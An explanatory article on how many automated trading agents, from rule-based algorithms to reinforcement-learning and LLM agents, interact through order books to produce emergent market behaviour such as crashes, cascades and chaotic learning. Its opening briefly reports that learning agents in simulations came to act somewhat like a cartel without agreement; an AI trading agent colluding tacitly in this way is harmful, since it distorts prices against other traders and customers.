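# How Many Automated Traders Together Produce Market Behaviour That No Single One Shows

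## Who are the automated traders, and how do their orders make a price?

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, currencies and other assets without a person approving each trade. A trading agent is any program that decides on and sends orders by itself, whether it follows a fixed rule or runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Firms test their agents before use, but markets full of tested agents have still behaved in ways that nobody designed. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. In simulations, learning agents have also come to act somewhat like a cartel without any agreement between them. Both kinds of behaviour arise from agents affecting one another, mainly through the market price.

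### The order book

A stock exchange's computer keeps an order book for each share, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. A bid is a waiting offer to buy. Suppose the book for one company looks like this.

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $50.03 | 600 |
| | $50.02 | 400 |
| | $50.01 | 200 |
| Bids | $49.99 | 200 |
| | $49.98 | 300 |
| | $49.95 | 500 |
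| | $49.90 | 1,000 |

No trade happens while the book is in this state, because the most any buyer will pay is $49.99 and the least any seller will accept is $50.01. The two-cent gap is called the spread. Traders often treat the midpoint, here $50.00, as the current price.

Now a pension fund sends an order to sell 1,200 shares at once, for whatever buyers will pay. The exchange matches the order with the highest bid first and works downwards: 200 shares at $49.99, 300 at $49.98, 500 at $49.95 and the last 200 at $49.90. The fund receives $59,947, a little under $49.96 a share. The order uses up the top three of the four levels of bids, so the best bid is now $49.90, for 800 shares, and the midpoint has dropped to $49.955. This one order lowered the share price even though the company's value did not change.

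An order's price impact is how far it moves the price. This order to sell 1,200 shares moved the best bid by nine cents, whereas an order to sell 100 would not have moved it. Liquidity is how much can be traded quickly without moving the price far, and it depends on the orders other traders have left waiting in the book. If every bid in the table were for half as many shares, the same order would use up all four levels and leave 200 shares unsold. Traders can cancel waiting orders in a fraction of a second, so the liquidity on the screen may be gone a moment later.

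Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread between the two prices. A market maker that buys at $49.99 and sells at $50.01 makes two cents a share, but the price can move against it between the two trades. If it supplied the 200-share bid at $49.99 and then had to sell those shares immediately at $49.90, it would lose $18, as much as it earns by buying and selling 900 shares. Market makers protect themselves by lowering both their prices after buying, and by widening the spread or withdrawing when the price moves fast. Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, describe market makers that use AI to adjust their spreads continually to order flow and volatility.

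After the pension fund's sale, new bids may refill the book and the price may recover, depending on why other traders think the fund sold. They have no reason to value the company less if the seller only needed cash, but they do if the seller knew of bad news. The book shows only prices and quantities, so traders can't tell from it why someone is selling.

### The main kinds of trading agent

| Trading agent | What it observes | What it aims at | What it does |
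|---|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | Shares left to trade, the clock, recent volume | Completing a large order cheaply | Splits the order into many small ones over time |
| Market maker | Its own holdings, the order book, volatility | Earning the spread while holding little stock | Keeps a bid and an offer in the book and reprices both |
| High-frequency trader | Each change in the order books of several exchanges | A tiny gain on each of very many trades | Trades in fractions of a second and holds positions briefly |
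| Trend follower | Past prices | Profit from a price move that continues | Buys after rises and sells after falls |
| Value trader | Company accounts, forecasts, the current price | Profit when the price returns to fundamental value | Buys below its estimate of that value and sells above it |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Market data and the payoffs of its own past actions | The highest total payoff over time | Tries actions and repeats those that have paid |
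| LLM agent | News, reports, prices and notes on earlier trades | The goal in its written instructions | Reasons in words, then sends an order |

The pension fund sold its 1,200 shares at once and got $53 less than they would have fetched at the midpoint. Execution algorithms are designed to reduce this shortfall. One might send twelve orders of 100 shares over an hour so that new bids can arrive in between. The simplest algorithms follow a fixed schedule. Others tie their pace to the market, for instance by selling one share for every ten that everyone else trades. Neither kind estimates what the share is worth.

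High-frequency traders are firms whose advantage is speed. Foucault and colleagues explain that exchanges sell them direct data feeds and space for their computers beside the exchange's own, while slower investors rely on combined price feeds that arrive late. Many of these firms are market makers. Others practise arbitrage, buying a share on one exchange and selling it on another where the price is slightly higher, which keeps prices on the exchanges close together.

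Trend followers and value traders respond to a falling price in opposite ways. A typical trend-following rule sells when the average price over the last few minutes drops below the average over the last hour. A value trader compares the price with the asset's fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth given the income it is expected to pay, so a lower price makes buying more attractive. Value traders therefore do the most to slow a fall that has no cause outside the market. They now estimate fundamental value using card transactions and satellite images as well as accounts. Foucault and colleagues see a drawback in this, because the evidence suggests that AI has made short-term earnings forecasts more accurate but long-term ones, on which fundamental value mostly depends, less accurate.

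Reinforcement learning and language models are ways of building a trading program, and a firm can use them for execution, market making or trend following. In older algorithmic trading, people wrote the strategy. Goldstein (2026), an economist at the Wharton School, says AI-powered algorithms are new because they find their own strategies, by trying different actions in different conditions and learning which work best.

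Q-learning is a simple form of this, and economists often use it in experiments on markets. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of a situation s and an action a. The entry is the agent's current estimate of the total payoff from taking that action there and choosing well afterwards. After each action the agent receives a payoff r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the entry by this rule:

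Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry for the new situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count, and α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the entry for "quote a two-cent spread when trading is quiet" is 10, the agent earns 6, and the best entry for the next situation is 8. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the experience is worth 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2, and the entry rises by a tenth of the difference, to 10.32. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally picks one at random because an entry changes only when the agent tries that action.

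The rule has no term for other traders. They affect the table only through r and s′, so if a payoff drops, the agent cannot distinguish a change in the economy from learning by its rivals.

A Q-learning agent learns its choices from repeated payoffs, while an LLM agent reasons from the text of its prompt and from patterns it picked up in training (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*). In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) divide an LLM agent into four parts. Perception takes in news, figures and charts, memory stores past trades and their results, reasoning produces a decision, and execution turns that decision into orders. The results go back into memory, so the agent's behaviour can change even when the underlying model does not.

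Xia and colleagues reviewed 185 studies, including 80 in which a system made trading decisions and the researchers scored the results on past data, in a simulation or in a live market. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit transaction costs. The order book above shows one cost that a test can miss. Crediting the agent with the best bid for all 1,200 shares overstates its proceeds by $41.

### How common each kind is

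Most share trading is already automated. Anand and colleagues, citing Foucault and colleagues, put the algorithmic share at 60–70% of trading volume in the United States and other major markets. They describe this as trading "based on machine learning", which looks too narrow because a plain execution algorithm or a rule-based market maker needs no learning, so the figure is safer as an estimate for all algorithmic trading. It also doesn't show how the volume divides between market makers, trend followers and others. Outsiders can hardly work that out, because public trade records include the price and quantity but not the rule behind the order. Foucault and colleagues do regard AI that makes decisions as well as forecasts as widespread in high-frequency trading, but trading firms have good reason not to disclose how much of it is reinforcement learning.

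Financial firms use the newer AI agents far more for office work than for trading. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the central bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, and published on 26 October. Of the 196 respondents, 105 answered in full. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Firms were most ready to use agents for coding, internal productivity and messages to customers. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% expected agents to take steps such as executing trades or initiating payments,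 even with planned deployments included. Firms chose whether to take part, so these figures may not represent the whole sector.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are similarly cautious and do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to the Chinese-language 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Large banks and funds have run execution algorithms for years, so the restriction presumably applies to the newer AI agents.

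Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, 30% of respondents used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, and the uses included some trading-related work.

Private investors have gone further and let AI agents trade for them. In May 2026 Robinhood, a US online brokerage, began letting customers connect an agent to an account and have it trade. *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* (The Paypers) describes the main safeguards. The agent can use only the money that the customer puts into a separate account, the app sends a notice of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. In September the company announced built-in agents for millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just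 rolled out trading agents to millions*).

By then more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and their agents were using Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day. The company gave both numbers at its customer summit, as reported in TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) and finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026). That is about 200 uses per account per day, but some may be requests for data rather than orders. Nobody can infer the agents' weight in the market from the number of accounts without knowing how much money those accounts hold. Language models also influence trades that people make themselves, since private investors increasingly ask them for financial advice, as Anand and colleagues note.

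### What the agents read

Suppose the pension fund sold its 1,200 shares only because it needed cash. The sale lowers the best bid from $49.99 to $49.90. A market maker that has just bought 200 of the shares lowers both its prices, and the cheapest offer is now $49.92. Somebody on a second exchange still bids $49.98, so a high-frequency trader buys on the first exchange and sells on the second, and the price falls there too. The lower price brings a trend follower's short moving average below its long one, so the trend follower sells. An execution algorithm that sells in proportion to trading volume detects the extra trading and sells faster. A value trader whose estimate is still $50 may start to buy, which pushes the price up. An LLM agent receives a prompt showing that the share price has fallen, possibly next to a news item about the drop.

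None of these agents has any record of why the fund sold. They have only the price and the volume, and each order they send in response changes the order book and so helps set the price that the others respond to next.

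## What does it mean to say that one agent does not predict the whole?

A firm usually checks a trading agent by running it on recorded prices and order books. This is an isolated test, meaning that one agent is tested against market conditions that do not change in response to its orders.

Suppose ten firms each test one selling agent on the order book that the pension fund faced, which held bids for 2,000 shares. In every test the agent sells 200 shares at $49.99, and every test is accurate. But if all ten agents sell at the same moment, their 2,000 shares use up every bid, leaving no buyer for the next seller. Together the agents receive $113 less than the tests predicted.

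The fallacy of composition is expecting a group to be able to do what each member can do alone. According to the economist Syll, Keynes often accused traditional economics of this fallacy.

The empty order book is a small example of emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole system that arises from interaction between its parts and does not appear when any part is tested alone. It is also an easy case, because anyone who knows about all ten agents can add up their orders. People who write about emergence often mean something stronger, and they tend to treat three different claims as one.

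| Claim about a collective pattern | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests of the parts do not show it | Ten sellers empty the order book | One faulty agent sells at any price, and does so in its own test too |
| Nobody can find it except by running the whole system | The fate of some patterns in the Game of Life, a simple simulation described below | Ten sellers empty the order book, which addition reveals |
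| It differs between runs of the same system | Learning agents try actions at random and settle into different habits | The Game of Life, where the same start always leads to the same end |

The claims need different evidence. A crash that no firm's tests revealed shows only that those tests missed something. A calculation covering all the agents might still have predicted it, and the market might behave the same way if the same day were repeated.

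### Systems that somebody has to run

In *More Is Different*, the best-known statement of the general idea, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of his examples is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had all the laws they needed.

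Another of Anderson's examples is relevant to differences between runs. Some crystals have an electrically positive end and a negative end. The laws of physics favour neither direction, so the crystal could equally well have formed the other way round, but once it is large it will not reverse by itself. Knowing the laws is therefore not enough to know which way a particular crystal points. Anderson doubted that such simple physical cases had a useful parallel in complex cultural systems, beyond the general lesson that taking a system apart is easier than working out what its parts will do together. His essay offers an analogy for markets but no direct evidence about them.

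A problem that goes unexplained for thirty years is hard, but the philosopher Mark Bedau wanted a more exact criterion. His paper *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines a state of a whole system as weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulation. Simulation here means applying the rules one step at a time, so the work grows with the length of the forecast.

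Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. A square of four living cells never changes. Anyone can work this out without a computer, because each of the four has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two.

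The R pentomino has only one more living cell than the square, but it grows into a large, irregular mass and throws off gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. It settles down after 1,103 steps. People learned this by running it, and nobody knows a shorter way to find out. Weak emergence is therefore a property of a particular pattern in a particular system, since the square's future is obvious under the same rules. A market may likewise have some features that need a simulation to predict and others that don't.

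Bedau conceded that he had no proof that a shortcut for the R pentomino is impossible, and based his claim on the fact that no one had found one. A related limit has been proved for the Game of Life as a whole. Conway showed that its patterns can carry out any computation, so no single method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down.

Philosophers have also questioned the definition. *Emergence and Simulation* (2009) examines whether a clear boundary separates simulation from other ways of deriving a result. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* discusses the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that weak emergence describes the limits of our knowledge rather than a feature of the world. Bedau would reply that even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to go through the steps. A trading firm does not need to settle this dispute, because it cannot use a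 shortcut that nobody has found.

### Rational buyers, unruly demand

In the 1970s economists proved a result about what individual good sense implies for a whole market. Their setting is an exchange economy, in which people own some goods and trade them at given prices. Write p for the list of prices, eᵢ for the goods that person i owns, and fᵢ for the goods that person i would choose at those prices with the wealth p·eᵢ, the value of what they own. Adding up what everyone wants and subtracting what everyone has gives the excess demand:

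F(p) = Σᵢ [ fᵢ(p, p·eᵢ) − eᵢ ]

When F is positive for a good, people want more of it than exists. The market is in equilibrium when F is zero for every good. Two properties of F follow easily from the behaviour of individuals. It is continuous, so a tiny price change never causes a jump in demand. It also obeys Walras's law, p·F(p) = 0, because people pay for what they buy by selling things of equal value.

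Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, showed that over some range of prices the excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial, a curve with any number of bends. He then asked whether continuity and Walras's law were the only restrictions. Rolf Mantel proved that they were for smooth functions, and Gérard Debreu proved it in general. Under the resulting Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, if a continuous function obeys Walras's law, then for prices above a set minimum greater than zero it is exactly the total excess demand of some economy of rational people with ordinary preferences, and that economy needs no more people than goods. Debreu (1984), in *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, concluded that rational choice puts "essentially no restriction" on total demand.

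Sensible behaviour can produce an awkward total. Suppose a pension fund must raise exactly $60,000 in cash, so at a price of p dollars it sells 60,000 / p shares. It sells 1,200 shares at $50 but 2,000 at $30. The buyers, as usual, buy more when the price is lower. They want 3,200 − 40p shares.

| Price | Buyers want | Fund sells | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 800 | 1,000 | −200 |
| $50 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
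| $40 | 1,600 | 1,500 | +100 |
| $30 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| $25 | 2,200 | 2,400 | −200 |

This market has two equilibria. From $60 or $40 the price moves back towards $50. But at $25 the fund sells more shares than the buyers want, so the price falls further. Comparing the two columns is enough to find the second equilibrium, without a simulation. Checking only that the buyers respond sensibly to prices and that the fund always raises its cash would miss it.

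The theorem has the same limit, because it starts from knowing only that everyone is rational. Someone who knew each person's demand at every price could add the demands up, so the theorem doesn't establish that anybody has to run the system to find out how it behaves. It does mean that even if every individual is known to behave well, the total could behave in almost any way.

The theorem also doesn't show that strange demand curves are common, because its proof uses whatever preferences and possessions produce the required shape. The law of demand, by which people buy more of a good when its price falls, can still hold for a whole market. Debreu mentions a 1983 result by Werner Hildenbrand that explains the market-wide law using facts about how consumers differ, in addition to their rationality. Syll therefore goes too far in writing that the theorem makes it impossible to extend the law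 from individuals to the whole market.

### A forecast that everyone shares

In the pension fund's market, people respond only to the price. Traders also respond to what they expect other traders to do, and the economist Brian Arthur devised a puzzle about this, named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), 100 people decide separately each week whether to go to the bar, which is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. They know only past attendance. Each person goes if they forecast fewer than 60 and stays at home if they forecast more.

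Suppose 100 people each go if they forecast attendance below 60 and stay home if they forecast more, and everybody forecasts the same attendance as last week. After a week with 35 people, all 100 go. They then all forecast 100, so nobody goes, and the week after that all 100 go again. The forecast is badly wrong every week, even though one person might do well with it if the other 99 used different methods. Switching to another method doesn't help if everyone switches together, because they will still all go or all stay home. A test on recorded attendance would miss this problem, because the record comes from weeks when few people were using the method.

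Arthur then simulated people who forecast in different ways. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago", and gave each agent a random handful of them. An agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating from week to week, but its average settled at 60.

The average corrects itself because agents switch to rules that have recently been accurate. If 70% of the forecasts were above 60 for a while, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then look accurate, more agents would use them, and attendance would rise. Similarly, regular cycles disappear because agents that detect, say, a three-week cycle act on it and so break it. Arthur found the same average with different sets of rules, but noted that this result would not hold if every available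 rule forecast fewer than 60.

In El Farol, therefore, anyone can predict one feature from the size of the bar, but Arthur could find another, next week's attendance, only by running the simulation. The simulation has no random element after the rules are assigned, so restarting it with the same agents and the same history would produce the same sequence of weekly attendances.

Researchers have since given the problem to LLM agents, which may be more likely than Arthur's agents to make the same forecast because they can share a model and a prompt. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a version in which an agent that goes to the bar earns 10 if fewer than 70% of the group go and loses 2 otherwise, while an agent that stays at home earns 1. Going has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of an uncrowded bar is above 25%. If ten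 agents all put that chance at 30%, they all go and the group loses 20, whereas it would earn 64 if six went and four stayed at home.

Takata and colleagues tested 20 LLM agents that could talk to one another. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that the agents formed social groups and that attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity, so they neither solved the problem nor all made the same choice. The bar problem has no market price, so this is weaker evidence about markets than experiments in which language models trade with one another.

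### Learners that never settle

Arthur's agents switch between ready-made rules. Other researchers have studied players who gradually adjust how often they make each move, and asked whether these players reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* (2002), Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer modelled two players learning rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium each player makes each move a third of the time. The players in the model make a move more often if it has scored well, and they never forget a result. If a tie is worth nothing to either player, their strategies circle the equilibrium in a regular way without reaching it. If a tie gives one player a small gain at the other's expense, the strategies can become chaotic, depending on where they start. A tiny difference in the starting point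 then grows exponentially, so two runs that begin almost alike soon differ widely. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) concludes that even intelligent players who adapt may fail to reach the equilibrium.

To find out whether such cases are special, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random. Two players each had 50 possible moves. A player's frequency xᵢ for move i depended on a score Qᵢ for that move:

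xᵢ = e^(βQᵢ) / Σₖ e^(βQₖ)

Qᵢ ← (1 − λ) × Qᵢ + Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ yⱼ

Here yⱼ is how often the opponent makes move j, and Πᵢⱼ is the payoff from answering it with move i. The sum is the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current strategy. The number β sets how strongly a player favours moves with high scores. The number λ measures memory loss. At 0 the player weighs all past results equally, and at 1 only the latest result counts.

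Whether the strategies settled down depended mainly on memory and on how far the players' interests conflicted. When one player's gain was nearly always the other's loss and memories were short, both strategies settled down. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, the strategies usually kept changing, either in a repeating loop or chaotically. In the most complex runs, a player might almost never make a certain move for a long time and then suddenly make it often. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer could find chaos in a game where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss because their players forgot nothing.

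In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) analysed games with very many possible moves. They found that the range of learning settings that lead to a stable outcome shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even in games with two players who have two moves each. This chaos was low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers describe the motion. Galla and Farmer point out that a careful observer can learn from past data to forecast such motion, at least a short way ahead. In their own 50-move games, the dimension could be so high that no realistic amount of data would be enough to forecast it.

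They consider financial markets a likely place for high-dimensional chaos, because traders have a huge number of possible moves and take years to learn. They noticed that payoffs in their chaotic games changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as market prices do. This is suggestive at best, since other mechanisms can produce the same bursts. The players in their games know what every move would have earned, including those they didn't make, and always learn by the same rule, whereas many trading agents don't learn at all. The paper on 2 × 2 games acknowledges that real players would probably change how they learn as the game went on.

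Some aspects of these models are predictable even when the models are chaotic. Galla and Farmer could usually tell from the type of game and the length of the players' memories whether strategies would settle, but they couldn't predict what a player would be doing a thousand steps later.

### Random traders in an orderly market

In the examples so far, the whole has mostly been more complicated than its parts. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) is the best counterexample. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs had no memory, strategy or forecast. Their only restriction was a budget rule: a buyer could not pay more than the goods were worth to it, and a seller could not accept less than its cost.

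Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the maximum possible gains from trade that a market achieves. Across five markets, random traders with the budget rule averaged about 99%. Human traders in the same markets averaged about 98%, and random traders without the budget rule averaged just under 80%.

A market with four traders shows where the efficiency comes from. Two buyers value the goods at $60 and $52, two sellers have costs of $45 and $55, and each trader wants to trade one unit. The best result is for the $60 buyer to trade with the $45 seller, a gain of $15. The other two then can't trade, because $52 is below the seller's cost of $55. If the $60 buyer instead trades with the $55 seller, and the $52 buyer with the $45 seller, the gains are $5 and $7, or $12 in total. The budget rule prevents every trade that would make a loss, so as long as trading continues until no permitted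 trade is left, the market achieves either 100% or 80% of the possible gains, however foolish the traders are.

This result is a strong argument against assuming that many interacting agents must be unpredictable. The lower limit of 80% on efficiency follows from the market's rules, so we can know it without running the market, and efficiency varies little between runs. But testing one of these programs alone would still show only random bids, which give no reason to expect an efficient market.

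Gode and Sunder also reported that prices moved towards the equilibrium price when their random traders dealt with each other. In *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997), Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found that this happens reliably only where the supply and demand curves are roughly mirror images. Suppose many sellers have a cost of $50 and a few buyers value the goods at $100. Competition between sellers should bring the price down to $50, but random traders will make deals anywhere between $50 and $100. Efficiency will still be 100% once every buyer has traded, since each deal yields the same $50 gain. To get prices close to equilibrium in such markets, Cliff and Bruten had to give their traders a simple ability to learn from recent bids and deals.

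Gode and Sunder told each buyer what the goods were worth to it, and that value stayed the same whatever happened to the price. In a share market, a trend follower's or market maker's willingness to buy depends on the price itself. This difference matters more for crashes, because the budget rule keeps trades within sensible limits only if those limits don't move with the market.

### Would full knowledge be enough?

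The parts of a market, together with what reaches them from outside, determine the whole. Somebody who knew the code and current state of every agent, the exchange's matching rules and every relevant outside event could calculate what would happen, so a sceptic can object that this unpredictability is only ignorance. Bedau agrees that the outcome could be calculated. His definition requires it, because no simulation could derive a pattern that the rules for the parts did not determine.

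In practice the calculation needs information that nobody has. Firms keep their code secret, and an exchange sees their orders but not the rules behind them. News arrives during the day, and some learning agents choose actions at random. If the market is chaotic, a small error in the starting state will eventually ruin the forecast. A simulation with estimated rules can still be used for forecasting, but its accuracy depends on how accurate the estimates are.

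Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. If a perfect forecaster told all 100 people that 45 would come to El Farol, all 100 would go. The forecaster could keep the number private or try to allow for people's reactions, but under Arthur's rules, no number below or above 60 would still be right after everybody had heard it.

Isolated tests are still useful. They can catch faulty code, and a good one records how an agent responds at many different prices. Finding the second equilibrium in the pension fund's market required both this information and the buyers' demand. A test of one of the ten sellers shows that it can sell 200 shares at $49.99, but provides no information about the other nine.

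## How can traders who each act sensibly make a price collapse?

The ten sellers who emptied the order book happened to act at the same moment. A price can also collapse without that coincidence, because one trader's sale lowers the price and the lower price can prompt the next trader to sell. Many investors decide in advance how large a loss they will accept on a share, and sell if the price falls that far. This stop-loss rule makes sense for anyone who cannot afford to lose more. When enough investors follow it, a small fall in price can trigger a series of sales that leads to a large fall.

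### A chain of stop-loss sales

Suppose N traders each own an equal block of the same company's shares. Each trader sells their block once the price has fallen by their own limit. The limits are evenly spaced between 0 and D percent below today's price, and each sale lowers the price by k percent.

A 1% price fall reaches the limits of N/D traders, and their sales lower the price by another kN/D percent. The feedback gain, g = kN/D, is this further fall per unit of price fall.

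g = kN / D

Now some outside event lowers the price by s percent. The sales that follow lower it by another gs, that further fall triggers sales worth g²s, and so on. If g is below 1, the rounds of selling shrink and the total fall is

s + gs + g²s + … = s / (1 − g)

If g is 1 or more, the rounds do not shrink. The price falls past every limit and stops only when all N traders have sold, after a total fall of s + kN percent.

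Suppose 500 traders each sell when the price has fallen by a set limit, the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 10%, and each sale lowers the price by 0.01%. A 1% shock then makes 50 traders sell. Their sales lower the price by another 0.5%, which makes 25 more traders sell, and this continues in smaller and smaller rounds until the total fall is about 2%.

| Traders | Feedback gain | Fall after a 0.1% shock | Fall after a 1% shock |
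|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 900 | 0.9 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10.1% | 11% |

After a 1% shock, 900 traders are just enough for the fall to reach the last limit, so the result is nearly as bad as with 1,000. The threshold is clearer after a 0.1% shock, when the price falls by 1% with 900 traders but collapses with 1,000. With 1,000 traders, the price drops by about 10% however small the shock is, so there may be no news bad enough to justify the fall.

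Every trader follows the same rule in all three rows. Tested alone, a trader would sell once, at its limit, as its owner intended. Each trader still does this in the collapse after the 0.1% shock, selling within about 0.1 percentage points of its limit.

So far k has stayed constant, but market makers often withdraw when the price moves fast. Suppose the same 500 traders face the 1% shock, but once the price is down 1.5%, bids become so scarce that each sale lowers it by 0.02%. The gain then rises from 0.5 to 1, and the price passes every limit and ends 10.5% down. A forecast based on the liquidity of a calm day would have predicted a fall of only 2%.

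Value traders work in the other direction. If they buy b blocks for every 1% that the price falls, the gain becomes

g = k (N/D − b)

With 1,000 stop-loss traders and b at 50, the gain is 0.5 and a 1% shock leads to a 2% fall. If b is above 100, the gain is negative and the price falls by less than the shock. But value traders can run out of money. If b is 50 and they can afford only 75 blocks, they stop buying when the price is down 1.5%. The gain then returns to 1, and the price reaches the limits of all the remaining stop-loss traders.

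The model leaves out a great deal. Real limits may bunch together, so the gain can be low for the first few percent of a fall and above 1 after that. New bids arrive over time, so slow selling does less harm than fast selling. The impact of a sale may not be proportional to its size. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) describes a common formula in which impact grows with the square root of the amount sold, so four times the selling moves the price only twice as far. Traders in the model also don't think ahead, but a real trader who expected the chain of sales might sell early or wait to buy at the bottom. The model explains why a threshold can exist, but a real market's gain has to be estimated from data.

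### The wobbling bridge

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the title phrase for the danger from shocks that a system generates or amplifies itself. This risk arises wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. They compare financial markets with the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge that opened on 10 June 2000. The bridge could easily carry the weight of the opening-day crowd, but it swayed so violently that some people clung to the side rails. It then closed for over 18 months.

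People push slightly from side to side as they walk, at about one full cycle a second, and the bridge swayed easily at that rate. If a thousand people walk independently, their pushes largely cancel out, and the chance that they all fall into step is practically zero. But when a gust of wind moves the bridge, everyone adjusts their stance at the same moment. Their combined push moves it further, so they adjust again. Danielsson and Shin argue that with enough people on the bridge, walking in step becomes almost certain.

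Tests after the closure put the threshold at 156 people. Up to that number, extra pedestrians made little difference, but ten more increased the movement sharply. Shin (2005) gives the threshold as 160 and says there was no outward sign of trouble below it. In the stop-loss model, by contrast, falls get larger relative to shocks as the gain approaches 1, which gives some warning. Someone who sees only the price may still miss this warning, because the price record does not separate the original shock from the selling that followed.

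Danielsson and Shin think that banks make the engineers' mistake when they estimate risk from past prices. This treats the market like roulette, where bets do not affect the result, when it is closer to poker. Many banks use value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on one bad day, and sell assets when it gets too high. Each bank is being careful, but if many sell together, prices move more and every bank's estimate rises again. In the summer of 2002, the UK's financial regulator relaxed a solvency test for life insurers to prevent forced sales of shares.

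*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes a later model in which traders act on the risk they perceive, and their trades determine the actual risk. The market is in equilibrium when perceived and actual risk match. If traders expect trouble, their trades make prices more volatile, so the forecast can come true because they believed it. A shared forecast had the opposite effect at El Farol, where everyone filled the bar because they expected it to be empty.

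### Lenders who protect themselves

A trader who has borrowed money may have to sell even when the price looks attractively low. Leverage is the value of a trader's holdings divided by the trader's own money. A fund that adds a $4 million loan to $1 million of its own and buys $5 million of shares has a leverage of 5. Suppose 5 is the most its lender allows. If the price falls by 1%, the shares are worth $4.95 million, but the debt is still $4 million, so the fund's own money is down to $950,000. The lender now allows holdings of only $4.75 million and makes a margin call, a demand that the fund put in more cash or reduce its position. A fund with no spare cash has to sell $200,000 of shares, which is 4% of what it held.

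More generally, a 1% price fall forces a fund at a leverage limit of λ to sell (λ − 1)% of its holdings. A fund at a limit of 10 must sell 9%, while a fund without debt doesn't have to sell anything. Suppose funds at their limit own a fifth of a company's shares, and selling 1% of all the shares lowers the price by 1%. A limit of 5 then produces a feedback gain of 0.8, and a limit of 6 produces a gain of 1. Each lender is right to make margin calls, because a lender that waits may not get all its money back. But together, the margin calls lower the value of the shares that secure everyone's loans.

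*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), by Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, simulates a market in which funds can borrow to buy underpriced shares, while other traders act at random. According to *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011), a fund below its leverage limit steadies the market by buying more as the price falls, but a fund at its limit has to sell, which pushes the price down further. Price changes in the simulation followed the normal bell curve when the funds could not borrow, but had fat tails when they could, which means that extreme changes were much more common than the bell curve implies.

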